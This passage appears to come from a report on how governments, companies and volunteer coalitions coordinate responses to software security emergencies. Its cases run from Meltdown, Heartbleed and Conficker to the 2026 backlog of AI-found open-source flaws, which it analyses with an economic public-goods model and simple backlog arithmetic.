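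A House committee then questioned Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft about Meltdown and Spectre. None had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws before they were published, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Senator John Thune, whose own committee had written to twelve organisations, said that only IBM reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk. Intel had told a small group of customers that included the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo. Thune's committee confirmed that Huawei had also known, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Intel said it had planned to tell the government, but the flaws leaked first.

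Thune's committee held a hearing on 11 July 2018. Joyce Kim, ARM's marketing chief, said her company had told some customers within ten days but not officials, because the flaws were so unusual. She expected companies to notify officials sooner in future. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's suppliers to report flaws promptly. Thune hoped to avoid a law, as Nextgov/FCW's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports.

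The best account of the companies' reasons is *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), given at the hearing by CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis. Companies feared that telling more people would cause a leak. They also thought it unfair to tell some governments and not others, and governments are both their customers and their regulators. Microsoft already had a programme that warned qualified governments five days before publication. Under the planned publication date, that warning would have gone out on 4 January, the day after the flaws became public.

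Manion did not think the fear of leaks justified excluding the US government. He knew of no leak by the Homeland Security Department's response teams, and of only a few in 30 years by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified. CERT/CC belongs to an institute that the Defense Department funds, so he was not neutral. But the handling of the 2008 DNS flaw supports his view, because officials knew of the flaw early and the details came out through private experts.

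It is less clear that leaving officials out did much damage. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" and thought the publicity had exceeded the actual risk. Some early updates made computers crash, and one for Windows 7 let any user read protected memory, but officials could not have written better ones. With earlier notice, they could have prepared advice for organisations that instead spent considerable effort trying to understand the flaws. The senators' stronger complaint was that several Chinese companies heard about the flaws before the department that protects American agencies did. That was a risk even if nobody in China misused the information.

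### Flaws that governments keep to themselves

Governments also withhold flaws from companies. An intelligence agency that finds a mistake in common software can report it to the maker or use it to spy. After the disputed report in April 2014 that the National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed, the White House explained how the government decides between the two. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies with different interests decide together whether to disclose a flaw. A White House spokeswoman said the process was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need, according to the Associated Press's *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014).

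Two weeks later, Michael Daniel, the president's cybersecurity coordinator, made the case for exceptions in *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). He argued that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or expose worse flaws, but that hoarding large numbers of flaws would leave Americans unprotected. Officials were therefore to ask how widely people used the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and how likely somebody else was to find it. They could also use a flaw briefly and then report it.

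The reasoning for staying silent about a flaw depends on the agency keeping its secret. WannaCry used exploits stolen from the National Security Agency, which had known how to attack Windows in this way before the public had a patch. Part of the government was therefore well ahead of any coalition, and its silence left everyone else to catch up.

### Rules that let competitors cooperate

Companies that share information about attacks are often competitors, so they may worry about American antitrust law. Some firms told the White House in 2009 that joint planning within an industry might look "collusive". They also worried that anything they gave to officials might become public, or lead to lawsuits or new regulation. Laws passed to deal with the year 2000 computer problem had addressed similar fears, but only for date failures.

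On 10 April 2014, three days after Heartbleed became public, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that they did not think antitrust law was, or should be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing of security information. They reasoned that technical data, such as a malware signature or the address of an attacking server, is very different from a company's prices or business plans, and that exchanging it is unlikely to weaken competition. The statement was guidance about how the two agencies would enforce the law, and did not prevent private lawsuits. Antitrust fears cannot have been decisive in the worst emergencies, since competitors had already worked together against the DNS flaw and Conficker without that assurance.

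Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies may voluntarily share signs of an attack with the government and with one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). In return they get limited protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, according to the American Public Power Association. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, adds that the public cannot obtain the shared material through freedom-of-information requests, and that sharing it does not waive a company's legal privilege. Privacy groups had objected to the idea in 2009, fearing that such protections would mainly shield companies from liability.

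Congress let the Act expire on 1 October 2025, revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, and in February extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of the first week of December, the Act is in force but will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

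Few of those involved seem to want the Act to end. The White House has asked for ten more years, and banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and to review how they share information. A firm that must check whether the Act is in force before it sends a warning faces the same kind of delay that the Homeland Security Department had over Heartbleed.

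### What changed after 2018

In 2014 the department needed permission even to look for Heartbleed. In November 2018 Congress turned the part of the department where Schneck had worked into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA inherited the continuous scans of civilian agencies described in its *Binding Operational Directive 15-01*, and the power to give those agencies binding orders. On 17 December 2021, a week after Apache released its upgrade for Log4Shell, CISA used that power to order them to update, protect or disconnect affected systems.

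For private companies the change was smaller. In August 2021 CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where officials and firms such as Microsoft, Google and Verizon plan together and share information. It gave companies the standing official contact that the Conficker volunteers had lacked. But membership is voluntary, and the finder of a flaw still decides whom to tell. During the React2Shell emergency in December 2025, early warning depended partly on personal contacts.

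### Who paid, and who answers for mistakes

The Council to Secure the Digital Economy, an alliance of technology and telecommunications companies, goes further. Its guide *Cyber Crisis* calls for voluntary arrangements in which "industry leads decisively". The companies argue that they have the networks, the tools and the experienced staff. The White House review had accepted that private firms build and run most of the infrastructure, but maintained that the government could not hand over its duty to protect the country.

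The claim also overstates the private side's contribution, because governments paid for much of what the coalitions used. Federal money has supported CERT/CC from the start and helped pay for SRI's analysis of Conficker. Without it, the volunteers would still have had their skills and contacts, but they would have lacked a permanent coordinator and some of their best research.

Coalitions are also hard to hold to account. Yahoo's users had no say in who heard early about Heartbleed, and members of the Conficker group found it difficult to hold volunteers responsible for their tasks.

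Courts and legislatures can demand an explanation, though their involvement does not guarantee better decisions, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains showed. Schneck had to explain to senators why her department lost five or six days over Heartbleed. Four years later, the Senate invited Intel to testify on why officials had heard nothing about Meltdown and Spectre, but Intel declined.

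## Why did coordination succeed at some tasks and fail at others?

Coordination succeeded when one good piece of work could serve everyone, or when a few parties could act for the whole internet. It failed when millions of owners each had to repair their own machines and gained little from it. Largely the same people blocked Conficker's domain names and failed to clean the infected computers, so skill and goodwill don't explain the difference. Economists have a simple way to describe tasks that depend on many people's efforts, and it explains much of the pattern.

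### Best effort, weakest link and total effort

Security is often a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. This tempts them to free ride, or leave the work to others. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it may instead depend only on the largest contribution, or only on the smallest.

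Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied these rules to computer systems, using the example of a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work, defence is a total-effort task. If the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters, defence is a weakest-link task. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a best-effort task.

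Suppose that five companies, A to E, depend on the same network. If *F* is the effort that counts, the network survives with probability *F*/(1 + *F*), so one unit gives a 50 per cent chance and nine units give 90 per cent. Each unit costs 1. Survival is worth 100 to A, 36 to B, 16 to C, 9 to D and 4 to E. A company on its own would add effort until the cost of a little more equalled the value of the extra safety. For a company that values survival at *v*, this happens at √*v* − 1 units, so the five would choose 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

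| Task | Result if they spend 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 | What self-interest leads to | Best for the five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort, max(x) | 9 | A alone spends 9 (90% chance), or B alone spends 5 (83%) | one company spends 11.8 (92%) |
| Total effort, sum(x) | 20 | A alone spends 9 (90%) | 11.8 in total (92%) |
| Weakest link, min(x) | 1 | each spends at most 1 (50%) | each spends 4.7 (83%) |

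In the total-effort task, the group never contributes the 20 units. Once A has contributed 9, more safety isn't worth the effort to anyone else. A also contributes less than would be best for the group because it ignores the benefit to the others.

Varian expects A to do the work in the best-effort task too, but with these numbers B could end up doing it. If B has already spent 5, A gets 83 by doing nothing and only 81 by spending 9, so the company with the most to lose can leave the work to one with less at stake.

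In the weakest-link task, nobody gains by doing more than E, the least willing participant. If everyone spent 4.7, E would lose, because its benefit would be only 3.3. But A would gain about 29 and could easily cover E's share.

### The three rules in real emergencies

Analysing a worm and writing a patch are best-effort tasks, because one correct analysis or patch serves everybody. In theory, such tasks should suffer most from free riding and weakest-link tasks least. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their results strongly agreed with the theory.

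The theory that people leave shared work to others only partly fits these emergencies. In 1988 several people worked out the Morris worm's attack on fingerd separately, without waiting for someone else to do it. They often did not know what the others had found, and the work itself was attractive. Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis (2013), in *Internet Security and Networked Governance in International Relations*, note that an interest in new and difficult technical problems motivates many volunteers. Checking old code is much less attractive, and free riding there was severe. OpenSSL's many users left that work to a few poorly funded maintainers.

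Blocking Conficker's domain names was a weakest-link task, because one missed name could undo the work against variants A and B. In such a task, nobody else can make up for a registry that does nothing, so free riding is less tempting. It also helped that blocking the first variants required only a handful of registries.

Adding participants makes a weakest-link task harder, as Varian shows, because any newcomer may be the least willing. Containing Conficker's variant C required help from more than 100 registries, and a few refused. Keeping an embargo is also a weakest-link task, since one leak ends it.

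Cleaning infected machines is a total-effort task in which no single repair matters much. If every owner values a safe internet at 4, as company E does, then by Varian's reasoning the owners will together put in 1 unit of effort whether there are 5 of them or 100. The best total for the group, however, rises from 3.5 to 19. Conficker's victims had even less reason to act, because the worm did little visible harm after its author fell silent.

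Varian considers liability as a remedy. In a total-effort task, whoever could prevent the failure most cheaply would pay for the harm to others. In a weakest-link task, a court would set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fell below it. The closest parallel in these emergencies was the card companies' pressure on merchants with unrepaired Year 2000 software. Pressuring millions of home users would be much harder, and Varian warns that each failure could attract many plaintiffs, each seeking the largest possible payment.

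### Where the scheme fits badly

Cleaning computers doesn't fit Varian's total-effort task, in which anyone's work can replace anyone else's. Microsoft had a large stake in clean Windows machines, but it had no right to enter them and do the work itself. The owners' reluctance therefore limited the cleanup, however much Microsoft was willing to spend.

Law and technology can move that limit. When police used Emotet's own update system to erase it, one team did what each owner would otherwise have had to do. Mueller and colleagues expected that software makers might one day force updates on all their customers, much as Google could already remove apps from Android phones remotely. They also warned that rival states competing for this power over each other's machines would create a new danger.

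Other cases fall between the three types. Blocking Conficker C's domain names was not purely a weakest-link task, because each missed name exposed only a small share of the infected machines. Repairing Heartbleed was a total-effort task, but a few hosting companies could do much of the work.

The Year 2000 repairs were hardly a public good. A firm that repaired its own payroll system got most of the benefit, so it had good reason to pay for the work even if nobody else did. That incentive explains the repairs' success more simply than coordination does, although banks and power companies still depended on one another.

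### Testing the rival explanations

Other explanations look to the people involved and their circumstances. The table sets five of them against seven tasks.

| Task | Prior trust | Company with a direct stake | Control point in few hands | Fixed date | Lenient or absent opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the Morris worm | yes | no, vendors were slow | no | no | yes | fixes for both software flaws within 29 hours |
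| Year 2000 repair | little | yes, the owners | no | yes | yes | mostly done in time |
| Blocking Conficker A and B | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | mostly held |
| Cleaning up Conficker | yes | yes | no | no | yes | failed |
| Patching DNS in 2008 | yes | yes | yes, for writing the patches | yes, by agreement | yes, at first | vendors released patches together |
| Rustock takedown | a court order mattered more | yes | yes | no | unclear | held |
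| TrickBot takedown | a court order mattered more | yes | only in part | yes, an election | no | new infections within two days |

**Prior trust.** Mueller and colleagues describe the Conficker response as networked governance, a lasting system of negotiation in which parties who depend on one another may cooperate or act alone, with no authority above them. *At the boundaries of peer production* (Schmidt, 2012) compares the Conficker response with the response to the 2007 attacks on Estonian internet services. Schmidt expanded the study into a dissertation, *Secrecy Versus Openness* (2014), based on interviews with participants. Estonia's defence minister spoke of a national security situation, but the country's civilian response team, bank security staff and specialists abroad did the work, with no part played by the military.

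Schmidt explains why these people relied on personal trust instead of contracts or orders. A market would have needed somebody to pay for updating every Windows computer and managing the response. A central authority would have needed the power to monitor and reconfigure machines around the world. Either would have been costly and slow to set up, whereas the network of acquaintances already existed. Its members vouch for newcomers and lose standing if a newcomer misbehaves. They trust each other enough that a network operator can disconnect a customer because a colleague at a rival company asks.

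Trust helps explain how quickly these groups started and why competitors shared secrets. It can't explain why some tasks succeeded and others failed, because the Conficker volunteers also trusted one another during the failed clean-up, and firms that had never met repaired their own systems for the year 2000.

Having a company with a direct stake doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, because Microsoft had a stake in both Conficker tasks and both takedowns in the table. The party with the most to lose didn't always act first either. The largest early buyer of Conficker's domain names was Support Intelligence, a small firm, rather than Microsoft. Members of the working group gave The Rendon Group motives that included altruism, publicity, professional contacts, selling data and the fear of being left out. Varian's model leaves out most of these rewards, since it assumes people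 gain only from a working system.

One explanation is that coordination succeeded where a few organizations held a control point. The two Conficker tasks, blocking domain names and cleaning infected machines, are the best test of this because the worm, the core group and Microsoft's interest were the same in both. Registries could block names for everybody, but no organization could clean all the machines. Mueller and colleagues call the registries the only indispensable actors, even though the registries mostly followed instructions from ICANN and the group's core.

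Internet routing, the other case in that study, shows a similar division. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and each network's operator decides which announcements to accept. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered Pakistan Telecom to block YouTube. The company did so with a false route, which spread by mistake through its international provider to the rest of the world and made YouTube unreachable. YouTube's staff and other operators restored service within 30 minutes to two hours, depending on the location.

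Preventing such mistakes has taken much longer. Operators can record their routes in shared databases, but the entries are voluntary and often incomplete or out of date. A proposed system of certificates would let networks check automatically who was entitled to announce a route. Many operators resisted it because whoever issued the certificates could revoke them, and so gain power over their networks.

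A fixed date seems to help when the people who must act will be harmed if they miss it. Computer owners could not postpone the year 2000, and failure would have hurt them directly. The Conficker group also had a date, 1 April 2009, which helped it enlist the country registries. That date did much less to motivate owners, since nothing visible would happen to their machines that day.

Success also depended on whether the opponent gave up. Varian models a contest between a defender and an attacker. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to keep it that way. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender has to do as much as it can. TrickBot's operators earned a lot from ransomware and kept coming back, while Conficker's author gained little from months of effort and stopped.

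The hardest explanation to dismiss is that coordination succeeded because the attackers did not press their advantage, as was true in both of Schmidt's cases. Members of the community told him that they had been lucky in Estonia, because slightly different attacks would have done more damage. The presence or absence of a control point still better explains why the same group succeeded at one task and failed at another, but nobody knows how long the blocking would have held against a more determined attacker.

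### What trust networks cost

Groups that depend on trust have to stay small. One of Schmidt's interviewees thought 500 people was an optimistic estimate for the core of the security community worldwide. An interviewee of The Rendon Group estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the Conficker group's members would turn up again in similar efforts.

Joining a private security group takes time. One researcher told Schmidt that members had sidelined him after he asked in a chat group for the source code of a criminal tool. He then captured malware himself, took it apart and offered them the code, which earned him access to their private channels. This is a sensible test of skill and patience, but it favours people who already have contacts and free time. Only about 5 per cent of the technical experts Schmidt interviewed were women.

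Nationality also affected coordination. The Conficker volunteers disagreed about sharing lists of infected machines with China, because the lists would also show an intelligence service which computers were open to attack. Some members' contracts forbade sharing them with China. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the group resembled "a US-based club" more than a neutral global community.

Trust also replaces checks that outsiders might want. A member of one network operators' group told Schmidt that colleagues must be able to count on a takedown "without any further evidence or argument". That saves time in an attack, but the customer who loses service has no say. Schmidt argues that the community's unelected members now make decisions that affect every internet user, and he suggests admitting representatives from outside the technical world.

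Members answer that openness would help criminals and could put people in danger. One interviewee described a Ukrainian hosting company whose computer centre was set on fire the day after it shut down its criminal customers' websites. Schmidt accepts that some secrecy is necessary but doubts that anyone has worked out how much. His interviewees with links to law enforcement stressed the need for secrecy more than the academics did.

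Small groups also tire quickly. Mueller and colleagues doubted that the Conficker model could have handled a second acute emergency at the same time. Open-source projects can divide dull work into small pieces and let strangers help, but a group that must vet every newcomer can't easily do so. Paying staff might help, though Schmidt warns that money and orders can weaken the enthusiasm that attracts volunteers. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now advises security teams to prepare for burnout.

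### How far the cases can be trusted

Seven tasks are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially when two of the tasks concern the same worm. Most of the accounts also come from participants. Microsoft, which helped lead the response to Conficker, calls it a "potentially groundbreaking template" in *The story of Conficker* (2009). The Rendon Group wrote its recommendations with the working group's core members, and ICANN (2010) invited members to comment on its review.

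The scholarly studies do not independently confirm one another, because Schmidt co-wrote the paper with Mueller, who also supervised his dissertation. Schmidt acknowledges that he studied two cases, both from before governments moved heavily into the field, and that his design could not show how effective the communities were. He also suspects that some interviewees overstated their independence from their employers.

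Better numbers would help, but few exist. Shostack and Dykstra (2024) point out in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* that no institution publishes vital statistics for computer security as health agencies do for disease. They write that even Microsoft would find it hard to say exactly how many Windows computers exist or what share of them have the latest patches.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of any record of coalitions that never formed or soon collapsed. More than one member told The Rendon Group that the Conficker effort was their first real success after a decade of attempts to work together. Those earlier attempts left few reports, so studying only well-known coalitions will make cooperation look easier than it was.

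Some emergencies also moved too fast for anyone to organise a response. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm scanned more than 90 per cent of the internet in under ten minutes, according to Healey, who worked on the response at an investment bank. His bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched its systems. He attributes the later decline in such widespread flaws partly to Microsoft, which stopped work on new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees learned to write safer software. Because this was one company's response to pressure from its customers and governments, a history of emergency coalitions would leave it out.

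## Can repair keep pace with the flaws that AI finds?

Repair has kept pace mainly where organisations pay staff to fix their own code. The backlog has grown in the open-source software that everyone shares, much of which volunteers maintain. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers patched about 530.

Each emergency from the Morris worm to Log4Shell involved one flaw or a handful. AI has since made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check each one, write a patch that the project will accept, and install the patch, and this work is piling up.

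### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

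Anthropic did not release the model, because the same skill helps attackers. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block dangerous output before it sold access to everyone. Until then, it gave the model to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the technology companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay by the amount of text it processed. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source maintainers.

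On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of Mythos-class models. On 9 June it released one such model, Fable 5, to the public and kept another, Mythos 5, for vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Glasswing's partners therefore had about nine weeks from the project's announcement before the public could use a model of this class, less than the 90 days a software maker customarily gets to fix a single reported flaw.

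By then, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. US export controls later cut off access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to the announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Defenders who rely on one company's model can therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to their work. In August, Anthropic began scanning business customers' code with Mythos 5 and sending them the results without giving them direct access to the model, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

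### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had listed 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to the company's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, nearly all at six outside security firms, and confirmed that 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

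These figures are not all subsets of one another, because the 530 include 175 that no outside firm had checked. Anthropic sent those directly because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. The model was also better at finding flaws than at rating their severity. Only 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws deserved a high or critical rating.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many maintainers were still within their 90 days, and some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. The company also conceded that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system.

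Later counts help show how much of the gap arose because repairs take time. The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 2,800 |
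| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 830 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 790 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 650 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 410 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 99 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6 per cent in May to 12 per cent in November, but the share of reports they had answered fell from 91 to 71 per cent. Some of the unanswered reports were probably recent, but the drop would also be expected if maintainers could no longer keep up with the reports.

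The increases are approximate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reports fell between October and November because the company found that many duplicated its other reports. The May total probably contained duplicates too, in which case the true increase in reports is larger than the table shows.

### A backlog calculation

A simple formula shows what these rates would mean if they continued. If maintainers receive *a* reports a month and patch *f*, a backlog that starts at *B*₀ will after *t* months have reached

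*B*(*t*) = *B*₀ + (*a* − *f*) · *t*.

On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Anthropic reports 650 flaws a month and maintainers patch 99, so the backlog grows by about 550 a month. At that rate, it would reach about 7,800 by early May 2027. Even if Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers would have needed 45 months at their current pace to clear the backlog. To stop it growing, they would have to patch flaws about six and a half times as fast.

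This is an illustration, not a forecast. Some reports are false alarms, and maintainers may reasonably decide not to fix trivial flaws. The patching rate may also rise as more reports reach their deadlines. But the formula counts only one company's reports, and maintainers receive reports from many.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which seems hard to reconcile with such a backlog. If every report took two weeks, only about 300 would be open at any time. The average probably covers only flaws already patched.

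A longer queue has formed before the reports reach maintainers. By November, some 28,000 suspected flaws had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor sent out. At 830 reviews a month, the firms would need almost three years to review them all, even if the scanning stopped. Most of these flaws are probably real, since reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the ones they checked, but they checked the most serious-looking ones first, so that rate may not hold for the rest.

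Companies that repair their own products have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped to find in a single version of its Firefox browser. Business customers using Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers. The same advantage helped large organisations to repair their systems for the year 2000.

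### The load on maintainers

In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty. The bounty, which paid people who reported flaws, had attracted a flood of low-quality reports written with AI. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Poireault reports that Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, the foundation that took over the work begun after Heartbleed, says this changed in the spring, when better models began to produce reports about real flaws. Stenberg came to value the tools, but maintainers then had more good reports than they could handle.

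OpenSSL's team told Poireault in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security list for its core "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so they would have time to design patches.

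Spotting duplicate reports should be the easiest part of this to automate, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* by Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with maintainers. Even a simple AI tool can compare a new report with the ones already open. It is harder to decide whether a flaw is real and how much it matters, because models tend to rate everything critical unless someone tells them what the program is for and what its developers consider a threat. Written guidance of this kind greatly reduced the false alarms for one Python encryption library, but someone on the project has to write it.

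Anthropic has responded to its shortage of reviewers by letting projects skip the review. In October it opened OSS Scanner, a free, voluntary service announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's strongest models scan a project regularly and send the results straight to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that this solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have time to check the results themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with serious, verified reports, which are the projects that need help least. Of the 5,087 reports on the November dashboard, 3,225 had already gone out without an outside check.

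### Who repairs, and who pays

Other programmes offer maintainers labour as well as reports. OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet on 22 June. Engineers ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then reproduce each finding, discard duplicates, reassess severity and write patches, which the maintainers may accept or refuse. OpenAI supplies its models, subscriptions and credits, and Trail of Bits committed its whole research staff to the first round, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

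In the first week the engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and the projects had accepted 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits reported. The volunteers who maintain aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and installed eight fixes within hours of a private report. But the week took a concentrated effort by dozens of specialists, and Trail of Bits would have to sustain that effort to make a difference to the backlog.

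Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June, pools the work of companies that depend on the same code. Its backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and several banks and telecommunications firms. A shared incident response team is to receive findings in confidence, so that maintainers deal with one partner instead of a hundred. Akrites will maintain important programs that have no maintainer. Members are to contribute engineers, write fixes or pay others to write them, according to Akrites' founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* (2026).

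Chainguard, a software security firm, leads Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies that removes duplicate findings, sends reports to maintainers in batches and rebuilds affected programs with the fixes. By late June, Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Maintainers may not have accepted all of the patches.

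In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell, which sells Red Hat's business customers fixes for the versions of open-source programs they run. Volunteers are often working on different versions. Poireault puts the project's funding at $5 billion. FINOS, a Linux Foundation forum for the financial industry, set up another group, OSERA, in June. Banks have a particular reason to organise because some had early access to the new models. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had approached his firm after finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

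Most of these figures date from the first weeks, so they show activity but not yet a smaller backlog. The signers of the Akrites letter set themselves a harder test, which is how many users have installed a patch. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the project publishes a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

### Gold Eagle

The US government's contribution is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, eight weeks after Glasswing began, and it opened on 14 July. It is supposed to collect and check reports, remove duplicates, and help decide which patches matter most and get them to the people who need them. Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot order them to fix anything.

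When the Gold Eagle initiative launched, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. Vulnerability reports were to come in through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, which CISA has since replaced for its own cases.

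A month after the launch it was still unclear how much Gold Eagle would achieve, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling flaws, thought CERT/CC had too few analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that one store of unpatched flaws would be a better target for hackers than a thousand separate companies. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for a new government body and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under the Trump administration.

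Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thought the worry about checking reports was already out of date, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes. He thought the government could usefully tell people about a flaw and what they could do about it. Officials know which industries foreign hackers and criminals are attacking, and volunteers usually don't. In response to the complaint about overlap, CISA said Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

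### Overlap, early access and self-reporting

According to the Akrites letter, when dozens of companies scan the same library and file separate reports without coordinating, they overwhelm its maintainers, and each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Yet companies and industry groups announced at least five separate programmes within about two months. Many of Athena's members also belonged to Glasswing or to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme. Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat signed the Akrites letter while running their own projects.

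Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a clearinghouse can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, because researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. Lorenc expects the groups to agree on an order for telling one another about a flaw. That would be an improvement, but maintainers would still have to learn who belongs to which group. Some division among the groups is also reasonable, since writing a patch for the current version of a program is a different job from adapting it for a bank's ten-year-old copy.

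Commercial programmes raise the same question of fairness as Heartbleed did, because those who get the model or the repaired software first are safe while others are still exposed. Lightwell's customers pay for their fixes, and Athena plans to rebuild affected programs before the flaws become public. Glasswing's partners got a subsidised start, but Anthropic chose them. Anil Dash, a technology writer, argued in April that public servants with no profit motive should make such serious decisions. He gave Anthropic some credit for a careful release, but thought its lead over less careful companies was luck.

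Anthropic replied that its partners' products protect billions of people who never hear of the programme. That is true of browsers and operating systems that update themselves, but less true of libraries whose users must install each fix. The company also suggested that it might eventually be best for an independent body to run the work. Akrites is the nearest equivalent so far, though its members include companies that sell the models and the repairs.

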